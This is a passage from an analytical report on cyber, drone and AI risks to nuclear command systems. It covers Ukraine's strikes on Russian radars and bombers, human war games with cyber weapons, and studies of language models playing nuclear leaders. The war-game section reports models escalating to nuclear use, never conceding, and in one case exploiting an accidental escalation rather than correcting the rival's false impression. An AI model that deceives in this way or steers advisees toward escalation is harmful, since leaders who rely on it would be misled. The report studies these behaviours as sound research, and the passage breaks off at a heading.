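The logical point is right, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters. Suppose there is an even chance that a system has a serious hidden flaw, and that each review would have a 70% chance of finding it. After three clean reviews, the chance that a flaw remains is less than 3%. But if no reviewer knows how to look for one in five of these flaws, the chance is still 18%, and more reviews of the same kind cannot bring it below about 17%.

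The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) notes that AI can help defenders as well as attackers find flaws. But each discovery would be a reminder that earlier reviews were less thorough than they seemed, so officials might feel less secure even after fixing many flaws.

Still, it is somewhat reassuring that no publicly known cyberattack has caused a false warning of nuclear attack or a launch, even though nuclear forces have relied on computers for decades. Other things would also have to go wrong before a flaw in one part of the system led to war. If two warning systems each had an independent 18% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both did would be about 3%. An attacker would then have to find both flaws, exploit them at the same time and convince the officers on duty that the warning was real.

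This reassurance depends on the two systems being fully separate. If both use the same faulty chip, the chance that both have a flaw could be as high as 18%. Shared suppliers, power lines and software therefore deserve at least as much attention as the search for individual flaws. Listing what two systems have in common is difficult, but easier than proving that neither has a flaw.

Deterrence is also sturdier than the word "bet" suggests, because the attacker has to gamble too. A country that hoped to disarm the United States by hacking would need to be confident that its attack would work on missiles, bombers and submarines at once, and it could not test the attack beforehand without risking discovery. These obstacles don't protect against a false alarm, though, because an intruder who wanted only to frighten a government could fail repeatedly and still cause a crisis by succeeding once.

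### What outsiders cannot know

The lack of any publicly known attack is weak evidence that none has happened, because a government that discovered an intruder in its nuclear systems would have strong reasons to keep quiet, as would the intruder. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* confirms that the United States regularly tests its nuclear communications, including with simulated launches, but the performance figures are classified. Those figures also have limits, since Shanahan says that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole system in a real crisis.

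Much of this secrecy is justified, because a published list of flaws would help an attacker. But it means outsiders cannot tell whether Blair or Morris was right about Red Domino, or whether the Air Force has fixed whatever the investigators found.

Far less is public about the other eight nuclear states, and the American government may not know much more than the public does. At the 2013 hearing, Senator Bill Nelson asked Kehler whether Russia and China could stop a cyberattack from launching one of their missiles. "Senator, I don't know," Kehler replied, according to Nextgov's *Officials Worry About Vulnerability of Global Nuclear Stockpile to Cyber Attack* (2013).

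## Ukrainian drone strikes on Russian radars and bombers, 2024–2025

Ukrainian drones have damaged Russia's nuclear forces, which no publicly known cyberattack has done. In May 2024, they hit a radar station that detects nuclear missiles, and in June 2025 they destroyed about 11 bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine is at war with Russia, but it has no nuclear weapons and is a third party to the nuclear confrontation between Russia and the United States. Its strikes are therefore the closest thing to a real test of whether an outsider with cheap weapons can push two nuclear powers toward war. Neither strike led to nuclear escalation, though it is less clear why.

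### The radars at Armavir and Orsk

On May 22 or 23, 2024 (accounts differ), drones struck the early-warning station at Armavir, in southern Russia. The station has two radars with a range of about 6,000 kilometers, which cover Crimea, the eastern Mediterranean and the Persian Gulf, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, reports that satellite pictures showed damage to at least one of the radars. On May 26, another drone flew about 1,800 kilometers to attack a similar radar near Orsk, close to the border with Kazakhstan. Pictures showed signs of fire around the site but no damage to the radar.

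A Ukrainian official confirmed that Ukraine's military intelligence directorate was responsible for the strikes and said Russia used the radars to track Ukrainian drones and missiles. An American official replied that the sites had played no part in the war. Both statements appear in *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024), a Washington Post story carried by the Anchorage Daily News.

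Ukraine's explanation is possible for the Armavir radar. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, calculated that the curvature of the earth limits the radar's view of Ukraine to a narrow sector that includes Crimea. Ukraine was firing American-supplied ATACMS ballistic missiles at Crimea, and the radar could probably detect some of them. But Acton (2024) points out in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* that those missiles penetrated Russian defenses with little difficulty while the radar was working. The explanation fails for the Orsk radar, which covers the Middle East and western China. Asked about this, the Ukrainian official said only that Russia had "switched all of its capabilities for war against Ukraine."

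### How a conventional strike can look like a nuclear one

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes the danger of entanglement, the use of the same equipment for nuclear and conventional missions. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) uses the term "incidental attacks" for strikes on shared equipment that are meant only to hamper the enemy's conventional forces. The victim has to guess the attacker's motive.

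*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) explains how a wrong guess could lead to escalation. The victim might think the attacker is clearing the way for a nuclear strike. Even a victim that doesn't think so might worry that its nuclear forces have become easier to destroy, and disperse its mobile missiles or issue nuclear threats to protect them. The other side could then mistake those precautions for preparations to attack. Acton, Li and Zhao think Russia might use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances.

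Their examples involve the United States, Russia and China attacking one another. A Ukrainian strike fits the argument only if Moscow suspects that Washington chose the target. Acton is sure that Washington did not, but thinks senior Russian officials must at least have wondered whether it did. Moscow regards NATO as a direct participant in the war, and Vladimir Putin has blamed "Anglo-Saxons" for the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines.

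The earlier false-alarm example, which used invented numbers, shows why this suspicion matters. In a severe crisis, a single alarm implied a 91% chance of attack, which fell to 9% if an independent sensor detected nothing. A Russian officer whose radar has been destroyed can't make that check, so the chance stays at 91%. If the officer also thinks that a strike on the radar is ten times as likely when Washington is preparing an attack, the chance rises to 99%. If the officer knows that Ukraine acted for its own reasons, the strike is no evidence about American plans, but the chance remains 91% because the officer still can't check the alarm against a second sensor.

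Damage to Armavir alone would do little to hide an attack by American land-based missiles, because they would come over the Arctic, which other radars cover. Armavir would mainly help detect missiles from submarines to the south. Acton thinks Russia has enough backup that the strikes probably did little harm to its warning system overall. He was more worried that Moscow would expect Ukraine to hit further radars. Losing a radar is also less dangerous if Podvig is right that Russia would still normally wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching.

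### The attack on the bomber bases

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small drones from trucks near several Russian air bases. The SBU had spent 18 months preparing the operation, which it called Spider's Web. The targets included Belaya, in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. According to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defense intelligence company Janes, the SBU aimed at five bases, but the explosives meant for one went off on the way. All the confirmed losses were at Belaya and at Olenya, in the far north.

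Estimates of the damage vary widely. The Ukrainian figures below come from President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, as reported by Daily Sabah. The American figures come from Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Reuters also reported the Russian claim.

| Estimate by | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Zelenskyy | 41 | About half of them |
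| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| Janes | 14, and possibly 8 more | 12 |
| Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister | No number given | None |

The lower American and independent figures are the most believable. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) gives the same likely losses as Janes: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane. Both counts rely on published videos and satellite images, so they are not fully independent of each other, but US officials, who presumably had better images, reached almost the same number. The damage to Russia's A-50 radar planes is less certain. Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists at least one as destroyed, while Janes thinks the drones may have damaged two.

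The seven Tu-95MS bombers were about 13% of the 52 that the Federation of American Scientists believed were in service. Russia no longer makes either type of bomber that it lost. It builds about one strategic bomber a year, so the Carnegie Endowment expects replacing the losses to take at least seven years. But the attack did not affect Russia's land-based missiles or submarines, and Russia's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack hardly changed.

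The Tu-95MS is a clear example of entanglement because it is a nuclear bomber that Russia also uses to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. One of the SBU's videos shows a drone flying beneath a bomber that already has a cruise missile under its wing. A German general said the drones hit some aircraft while crews were preparing them for attacks on Ukraine, according to StratNews Global's *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia's Strategic Bombers*. Ukraine therefore had a much better conventional reason to attack the bombers than to attack the radar at Orsk.

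#### What it cost and what AI did

The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, according to *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Ukraine says it used 117, so together they cost about $70,000 to $117,000. Ukraine put the damage at $7 billion, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine strike on Russian bombers could escalate war, Kellogg says*. Even if the true damage was a tenth of that, every dollar spent on drones destroyed roughly $6,000 worth of aircraft or more. This leaves out the trucks, the smuggling and a year and a half of work by a national intelligence service, which probably cost far more than the drones.

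AI seems to have played a small part. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and "switched to performing a mission using artificial intelligence along a preplanned route," but ordinary autopilots can also follow a preplanned route. CSIS thinks AI probably also helped the pilots aim at weak points on the aircraft, and reports that Ukraine trained it on old Soviet bombers in a museum. It acknowledges that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack the Spider's Web Still Needs Humans* finds "no direct evidence" that AI guided the drones in their final approach, and gives most of the credit to human planning and deception.

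The evidence of AI guidance is even weaker for the radar strikes. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, write that AI-guided drones damaged Russian early-warning radars as well as bombers, but the only source they cite is a news article about the bomber attack. These strikes provide good evidence that cheap drones can reach nuclear forces, but little about what AI adds.

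### What Russian doctrine allows

Russia's published doctrine covers attacks of this kind. The version in force in May 2024, translated in CNA's *Foundations of State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2020), lists conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. One is an attack, nuclear or not, on important state or military sites whose loss could disrupt nuclear retaliation.

Acton wrote that this is exactly what happened at Armavir, but recommended taking the threat "seriously rather than literally." He considered nuclear use unlikely because it would be so disproportionate, and expected a worried Russia to be more likely to make threats or raise the alert level of its forces. Armavir may not meet the condition even if it is read literally, since losing one radar in a system with backups would not necessarily disrupt retaliation.

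In November 2024, between the two attacks, Putin approved a broader doctrine. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) keeps the condition about disrupting retaliation and makes three relevant changes:

- If a country without nuclear weapons attacks Russia with a nuclear state's support, Russia regards this as a joint attack by both.
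- A conventional attack can justify nuclear use if it critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territory. The 2020 text required a threat to "the very existence of the state."
- Russia may consider nuclear use if it receives reliable data that a massive air attack, including one by drones, is crossing its border.

The first of these could cover almost anything Ukraine does with American help. The bomber attack does not fit the others well, because the drones took off inside Russia and the losses did not threaten Russia's sovereignty. The doctrine also only defines when nuclear use is possible. It leaves the decision to the president and includes keeping adversaries uncertain among its principles, so the lack of a nuclear response does not prove the threat was empty.

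The United States made a similar threat in 2018, when the first Trump administration said it might use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on American warning and command systems. Acton asks American officials to imagine how they would react if someone hit one of their own early-warning radars.

### Warnings from Washington and Moscow

After the radar strikes, the United States told Kyiv it was concerned. An American official explained to the Washington Post that Russia might think it had become less able to detect a nuclear attack, but said the United States had "no intention whatsoever" of launching one. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that early-warning sites should be off-limits.

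Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian senator and former deputy prime minister, suggested that the United States might have known about the Armavir strike or even directed it. On June 3, Ryabkov warned that Russia's response might be asymmetrical and that the United States would feel the consequences, according to Report's *Ryabkov warns of asymmetric response to Ukraine's attacks on Russia's military targets* (2024). But he said it would be irresponsible to speculate about what it would be (Interfax's *Moscow extremely careful about strategic parity with U.S*). Russia was already holding exercises with short-range nuclear weapons that month, but it had announced them more than two weeks before the first strike.

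The bomber attack alarmed Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine. He said the risk was "going way up" because after an attack on nuclear forces "you don't know what the other side is going to do" (Reuters' *Trump envoy says risk levels 'going way up'* (2025)). Washington said Kyiv had given it no notice. Three days after the attack, Putin told Trump by phone that Moscow would have to respond, and Russia urged the United States and Britain to restrain Kyiv.

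Novaya Gazeta Europe's *US says Russian retaliation for Operation Spider's Web yet to come* (2025) reports that American officials expected Russia to retaliate against Ukraine with missiles and drones. Russia continued to bombard Ukrainian cities. Civil.ge's *Moscow Calling* reports that Ryabkov accused Kyiv of exaggerating the damage and said Russia's strategic forces "remained" on full alert, which suggests that their alert level had not changed. No public evidence shows that Russia raised the readiness of its nuclear forces after either attack.

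### Was this an easy case?

An optimist could conclude that governments can tell a third party's attack from the start of a nuclear war, even when they distrust its backers. Rogozin openly suspected American involvement in the radar strikes, yet Russia did not act as if American missiles were coming. The physical evidence helped, because a country planning to destroy Russia's nuclear forces would be unlikely to begin by damaging one south-facing radar and then wait several days before sending a drone to another. Petrov reasoned similarly in 1983, when he decided that a real attack would involve more than five missiles.

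Almost everything about the attacks on Russia's radars and bombers made them easy to interpret. Russia and Ukraine had been openly at war for more than two years, and Ukraine had often struck targets deep inside Russia. A Ukrainian official admitted responsibility for the radar attacks within days, and Ukraine's security service, the SBU, released videos of the bomber attack almost immediately. Moscow and Washington were talking. Russia could retaliate against Ukraine with conventional weapons, so it did not have to choose between a nuclear response and none. Neither attack coincided with a false alarm, so Putin had days to consider what to do.

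Both explanations are probably partly right, but the ease of the case seems to explain more. Russia never had to work out who had attacked it, which is the hard part of any false-flag operation, only whether Washington had helped. That was still a serious question, and it is somewhat reassuring that Russian suspicion did not turn into panic. But believing that the United States helped Ukraine choose a target is much less alarming than believing that it is about to launch its missiles.

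Most of these advantages would disappear if an anonymous group hit the same radar in peacetime. Russia would have no war to explain the strike and no obvious target for retaliation, and no patron could urge the attackers to show restraint. Washington could still phone Moscow to deny involvement, but it could not point to a government that had claimed the attack. The group could claim responsibility and publish a video, as the SBU did, but a group that wanted to provoke a catalytic war would have good reason to keep quiet.

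Such a group would find the attack much harder than the price of the drones suggests. Ukraine needed an intelligence service to organize the bomber attack and needed a drone that could fly about 1,800 kilometers to reach Orsk. A few small drones would look nothing like an American first strike, so damage to one radar when tensions are low would probably lead to an investigation and accusations. The outcome is much harder to predict if the attack comes during a crisis between Russia and the United States and a false alarm follows before anyone has identified the attacker.

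## War games with hackable command systems and with AI players

There is no public record of anyone hacking a nuclear force during a nuclear crisis, so researchers use war games to study how leaders would react. In the largest such game, people led a country that could hack its rival's nuclear command system (NC3) or whose own system was vulnerable to hacking. In several newer games, AI models play the leaders.

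### Teams with a cyber weapon

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran one game with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Thailand, Norway and Argentina. Most players were American, and more than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. About one in six had nuclear expertise.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power. In the first scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbor of equal strength stirs up a revolt in a disputed region, declares the region its own and says it might use nuclear weapons to keep it. In the second, more intense scenario, the neighbor invades and mobilizes its nuclear forces, and the team learns that the neighbor is considering a first strike. The team wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from a list of sixteen actions. Nobody played the neighbor,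 so every team faced the same situation.

The organizers randomly assigned teams to four conditions. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbor's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the neighbor had such a weapon and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness it exploited. A third group had both the weapon and the weakness, and a control group had neither.

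| Condition | Used the weapon, first scenario | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the weapon, second scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon only | 45% | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | About half that rate | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | | 28% | | 0% |
| Neither | | 28% | | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with the cyber weapon used them in the second. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams did so. If the cyber weapon made no difference, the chance that all nine would have had it is about 1 in 700. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less reliable, because those figures represent about six teams and three teams.

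#### Why the weapon mattered more than the weakness

The weapon seems to have made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to destroy or disable the neighbor's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included hacking. Nineteen of those 39 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes. A weapon that blocks launches for an unknown time gives its owner a reason to attack quickly, before the neighbor regains control of its missiles. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay had described this temptation in 2017.

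Teams also believed in the weapon with little evidence. In the second scenario, slightly more than 30% of the teams that didn't have the weapon still included it in their plans.

The weakness had the opposite effect. In the group that had only the weakness, 60% of players in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it made them more cautious about nuclear use. One explained that the team "thought NC3 might be compromised." This is evidence against the fear that a country with hackable weapons will rush to use them. However, these teams knew only that an attack was possible, not that one had begun.

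To keep hackers from blocking retaliation, many teams planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch. One team authorized its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), even if no nuclear weapon had exploded. Under that plan, a third party could start a nuclear war by hacking alone if the commanders blamed the neighbor for the attack.

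Teams that announced such plans hoped this would deter an attack, and they may have been right. Schwartz and Horowitz found some, though inconsistent, evidence that nuclear threats are more credible or effective when a machine would carry them out. A government might therefore accept a higher risk of accidental war to make its threats more believable.

#### What the game leaves out

Schneider and colleagues made the cyber weapon stronger than a real one is likely to be. Earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely affect behavior, and the researchers wanted to see whether even an extreme case would.

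The game also tested only the blocking of launch orders, not forged warnings of attack. No one played the neighbor, so the game cannot show how a government would react on discovering that someone had cut off its nuclear forces, which is the reaction that would matter most for inadvertent escalation.

Group discussion may have prevented some nuclear use in the games. One player reported being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons, whereas an American president can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

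The most worrying result for AI is that players who had the weapon were more confident. The game suggests that if AI leads a nuclear-armed government to believe it can disable a rival's command system, that government will take more risks, whether or not the weapon works. A minister who has seen an AI model take over a test network may not appreciate how different a missile force is from that network.

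### Do cyberattacks provoke armed retaliation?

Governments have hacked one another for decades without going to war over it. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, reviews databases of incidents, studies of hacking during wars, war games and survey experiments. This evidence suggests that cyber operations do not make crises more violent and may sometimes calm them.

In a survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to different kinds of attack. People were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even when they thought it was as serious as a conventional attack. Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared records of hacking and fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2016 and found no clear sign that the hacking changed the fighting.

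Several factors may explain this restraint. Most cyberattacks do little lasting physical damage, and they don't provoke the anger that deaths do. A government can also respond to one with a cyberattack of its own. One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

This evidence is only a rough guide to nuclear systems, because the public record contains no attack on a nuclear command system. Hackers also choose their targets partly by how they expect the victim to respond, so the record mostly covers attacks that seemed safe to carry out.

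The reasons for restraint may also be weaker there. A government can wait out a power cut, but one that loses its warning data for an hour during a crisis cannot be sure that nothing harmful happened in that time. Some governments have said they might not wait. In a 2022 law, North Korea threatens a preemptive nuclear attack if its leadership judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

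Schneider thinks the most dangerous cyberattacks are those that exploit leaders' trust in their data. Network design also matters. A network with a few large hubs is efficient, but a rival is more tempted to strike first because the damage is easier to predict. A complex network that also serves conventional forces is harder to disable, but misunderstandings and accidents become more likely. Many small, separate nodes would be safest, but slower and more expensive. This is a sensible argument from network theory, though nobody has tested it on a nuclear force.

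The reassuring evidence probably applies best to an intrusion into an ordinary supporting network when tensions are low, and least to the loss or corruption of warning data in a severe crisis.

### Language models as national leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first widely discussed nuclear war game between language models, which is now mostly of historical interest. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, copies of one model ran eight imaginary nations for fourteen simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

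In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer contests between two superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. The imaginary countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with far more warheads and the other with a far larger army.

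On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose simultaneously from 30 options: eight ways to yield, a return to the starting positions, and 21 steps from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. The side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

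Payne also built in accidents. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the side whose action escalated knew it was an accident.

#### Nuclear use and deadlines

Payne reports that 20 of the 21 games (95%) involved tactical nuclear use. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. The 95% may be slightly too high, because Payne seems to have counted every action from a limited nuclear strike upward, and two of the options above that level are threats rather than attacks.

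All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the accident rule raised it to all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum critique, is about these two cases. The rule could only make actions more severe, whereas a real breakdown in communications might also delay or stop an attack.

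Nine games had no deadline in the story, and twelve ended after at most 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out wins in games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

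GPT-5.2 changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one, reaching tactical nuclear use in one of six and all eight, respectively. When it was behind on the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat." This fits the pattern in Leo Keay's simulations. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different stories, some more frightening, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

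In about 650 decisions, none of the models chose any of the eight ways to yield. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times. Threats seldom persuaded the rival to back down. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

### Why the models escalated

The game's rules partly explain this. A model that made a concession lost ground unless its rival also made one, and the game did not reward keeping the peace. Real leaders can benefit from a concession, as in 1962, when President Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, which helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis.

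The wording of the prompts also encouraged the models to attack. In one scenario, Payne told the models that whichever side struck first would probably survive and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. A model that then attacks may simply be acting on what the prompt told it.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, tested the effect of goals on AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear states. Players that set their own objectives found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, which may be another reason the results differ from Payne's. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games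 with a single model to separate the two explanations.

Training may also matter. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on these books and statements could easily learn an inaccurate picture of how leaders talk in private.

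A much larger test, in which the models had no territory to win, produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 situations written by experts, about half of them crises that could escalate, and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model, and almost all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and it also recommended no escalation more often than any other model.

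These figures are not directly comparable with Payne's 95%, which counts whole games averaging about 31 decisions each. If a model had an independent 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, about 45% of such games would include it. Counting whole games therefore explains a good part of the gap. The scoring, the prompts and the rival's escalation probably explain much of the rest.

### What the games can say about real leaders

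None of these games can predict how a president would behave. The players in Schneider's game could go home after three hours, and a language model has no family or country to lose. The designers also chose the options and how to describe them. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data about models, whereas war games are supposed to study human judgment.

That objection matters less if the question is what an AI adviser would tell a leader. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that nobody is giving nuclear codes to ChatGPT, but that models are beginning to support human strategists. Rivera and colleagues warned that people might come to follow such advice with little thought. An overloaded leader would have even less time to question it, which makes automation bias more likely.

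GPT-5.2 behaved differently under deadlines, which suggests that officials should test an AI adviser under the conditions in which they would use it. A model that looks cautious in an exercise without a deadline might recommend a nuclear strike when told that only one turn is left. A leader who consults AI because there is no time to read the reports will probably mention the deadline in the question.

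A model can also give different advice when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on average, a leader who asks once has a 20% chance of getting that recommendation, and whichever answer comes back won't show that the advice varies. Asking several times would reveal the variation, but not a bias that appears in every run.

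Small changes in the question can also change the models' answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Such differences may be reasonable because countries have different forces and doctrines. But an analyst who used the same models to predict North Korea's behavior might see an ambiguous move as more threatening. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

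An adviser can also mislead by leaving options out. If a model behaved as the players did in Payne's game, its list of options would contain many ways to apply pressure and no concessions. A rested staff would notice, but a tired one might choose the mildest item on the list and consider it restraint. Planners could guard against this by requiring every list to include a concession and the option to wait.

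### An experiment with a hidden third party

The players in Schneider's game knew that the cyber weapon aimed at them belonged to the neighbor. Payne's game had only two states, and Payne leaves crises with more parties to future work. So neither game tests whether an outsider could turn two nuclear powers against each other without being noticed.

The closest case is Payne's accident rule, under which a state could escalate by accident and its rival could not tell that the escalation was unintended. The state could have explained this in a public statement, but some models exploited the misunderstanding instead. In one game, Gemini reasoned that its accident had made it look more willing to take risks and that it could use this to keep territory. This casts doubt on the hope that two states tricked by an outsider would talk to each other and discover the trick, because a government that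 looks dangerous as a result of somebody else's act may prefer not to correct the impression.

European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental war games in which people and machines work together under pressure. One such game could put two human teams in separate rooms as the leaders of rival nuclear states, with a line between them. Partway through the crisis, one team would find an intruder in its warning network. The organizers would assign each game to one of three versions:

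- An outsider is responsible, and neither team knows it.
- The other team's own intelligence service is responsible, and that team knows it.
- There is no intruder.

The second version is needed because, without it, a team that always blamed outsiders would appear to have good judgment. In each version, half the teams would have an AI model to summarize their messages, and the other half would read everything themselves. The organizers could also vary the number of messages and the time available, to separate the effect of overload from the effect of a single convincing falsehood. They would record whom each team blamed and how confidently, whether it called the other room, and whether it raised its nuclear alert or attacked.

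Nuclear use would be too rare to serve as the main measure. If the deception raised it from 5% of teams to 15%, the organizers would need about 140 teams in each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nuclear alert would work better because teams choose it more often. In Schneider's control group, 28% of teams chose it in the first scenario, and if deception raised that to 50%, about 75 teams per version would be enough. Three versions would then require about 225 teams, roughly twice as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited, and the number would be higher if teams in the same game influenced each other's choices. Language models could play the game first to expose confusing instructions, a role close to the one Panda and Reddie recommend for them.

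## Human-control pledges, fail-safe reviews and hotlines

Some teams in Schneider's war game planned to automate their nuclear retaliation in case hackers cut off their leaders. Several governments have promised that humans will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The promise is sensible, but none of the false alarms, hoaxes and forgeries in the earlier cases involved a machine that could launch a weapon. Other safeguards address the steps that did go wrong in those cases.

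### Promises that humans will decide

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | The United States, Britain and France | Humans will control all actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the rule that people must act to carry out a president's order |
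| November 2025 | 115 states at the UN | Nuclear states should keep humans in control of command systems that use AI |
| November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi | Humans should take part in major military actions that use AI |

The three Western powers made their pledge in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The American law is only a statement of policy in the annual defense act. A stricter 2023 bill would have barred federal funding for any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

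Eight states voted against the resolution in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and 44 abstained. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Three of these four had already made a similar pledge, so they presumably objected more to the text or the forum than to the principle. The full Assembly adopted the non-binding resolution the next month.

The newest commitment, an agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI, is also the vaguest. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described it in a television interview after the two leaders met in Shenzhen. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions." A drone that chose its own target in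 a minor skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The pledges also cover different steps. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Western pledge also covers actions that inform it, which could include assessing a warning. Su and colleagues found broad agreement on the need for human control but no clear definition of which actions it covers. Some governments may want a human "in the loop", whose approval the machine needs before it acts, while others may accept a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can stop it. Governments define NC3 differently too. In China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the American definition includes much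 of the infrastructure for monitoring threats, planning and making decisions.

Even the broadest pledge does not help people who decide on the basis of false information, as the ship incident showed.

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop where groups went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no new technology, and the second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruptions. In the third, software also warned players where bias might affect their judgment. Players tended to trust AI when it confirmed their views and dismiss it when it did not. If leaders behave the same way, a human who already expects an attack is unlikely to correct an AI system that wrongly reports one. The workshop cannot show how well the bias warnings worked, because every group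 played the rounds in the same order and had more practice by the third.

Nobody can verify the pledges either. A foreign inspector could not tell whether a command system will always wait for a person, and a programmer could change the system after the inspector left. The pledges still have some value, because they are easy for governments to make and give officials a reason to reject a new Perimetr. But if Singer is right that no leader wants to give up the decision to launch, they mostly forbid something that governments were not going to do.

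### Fail-safe reviews

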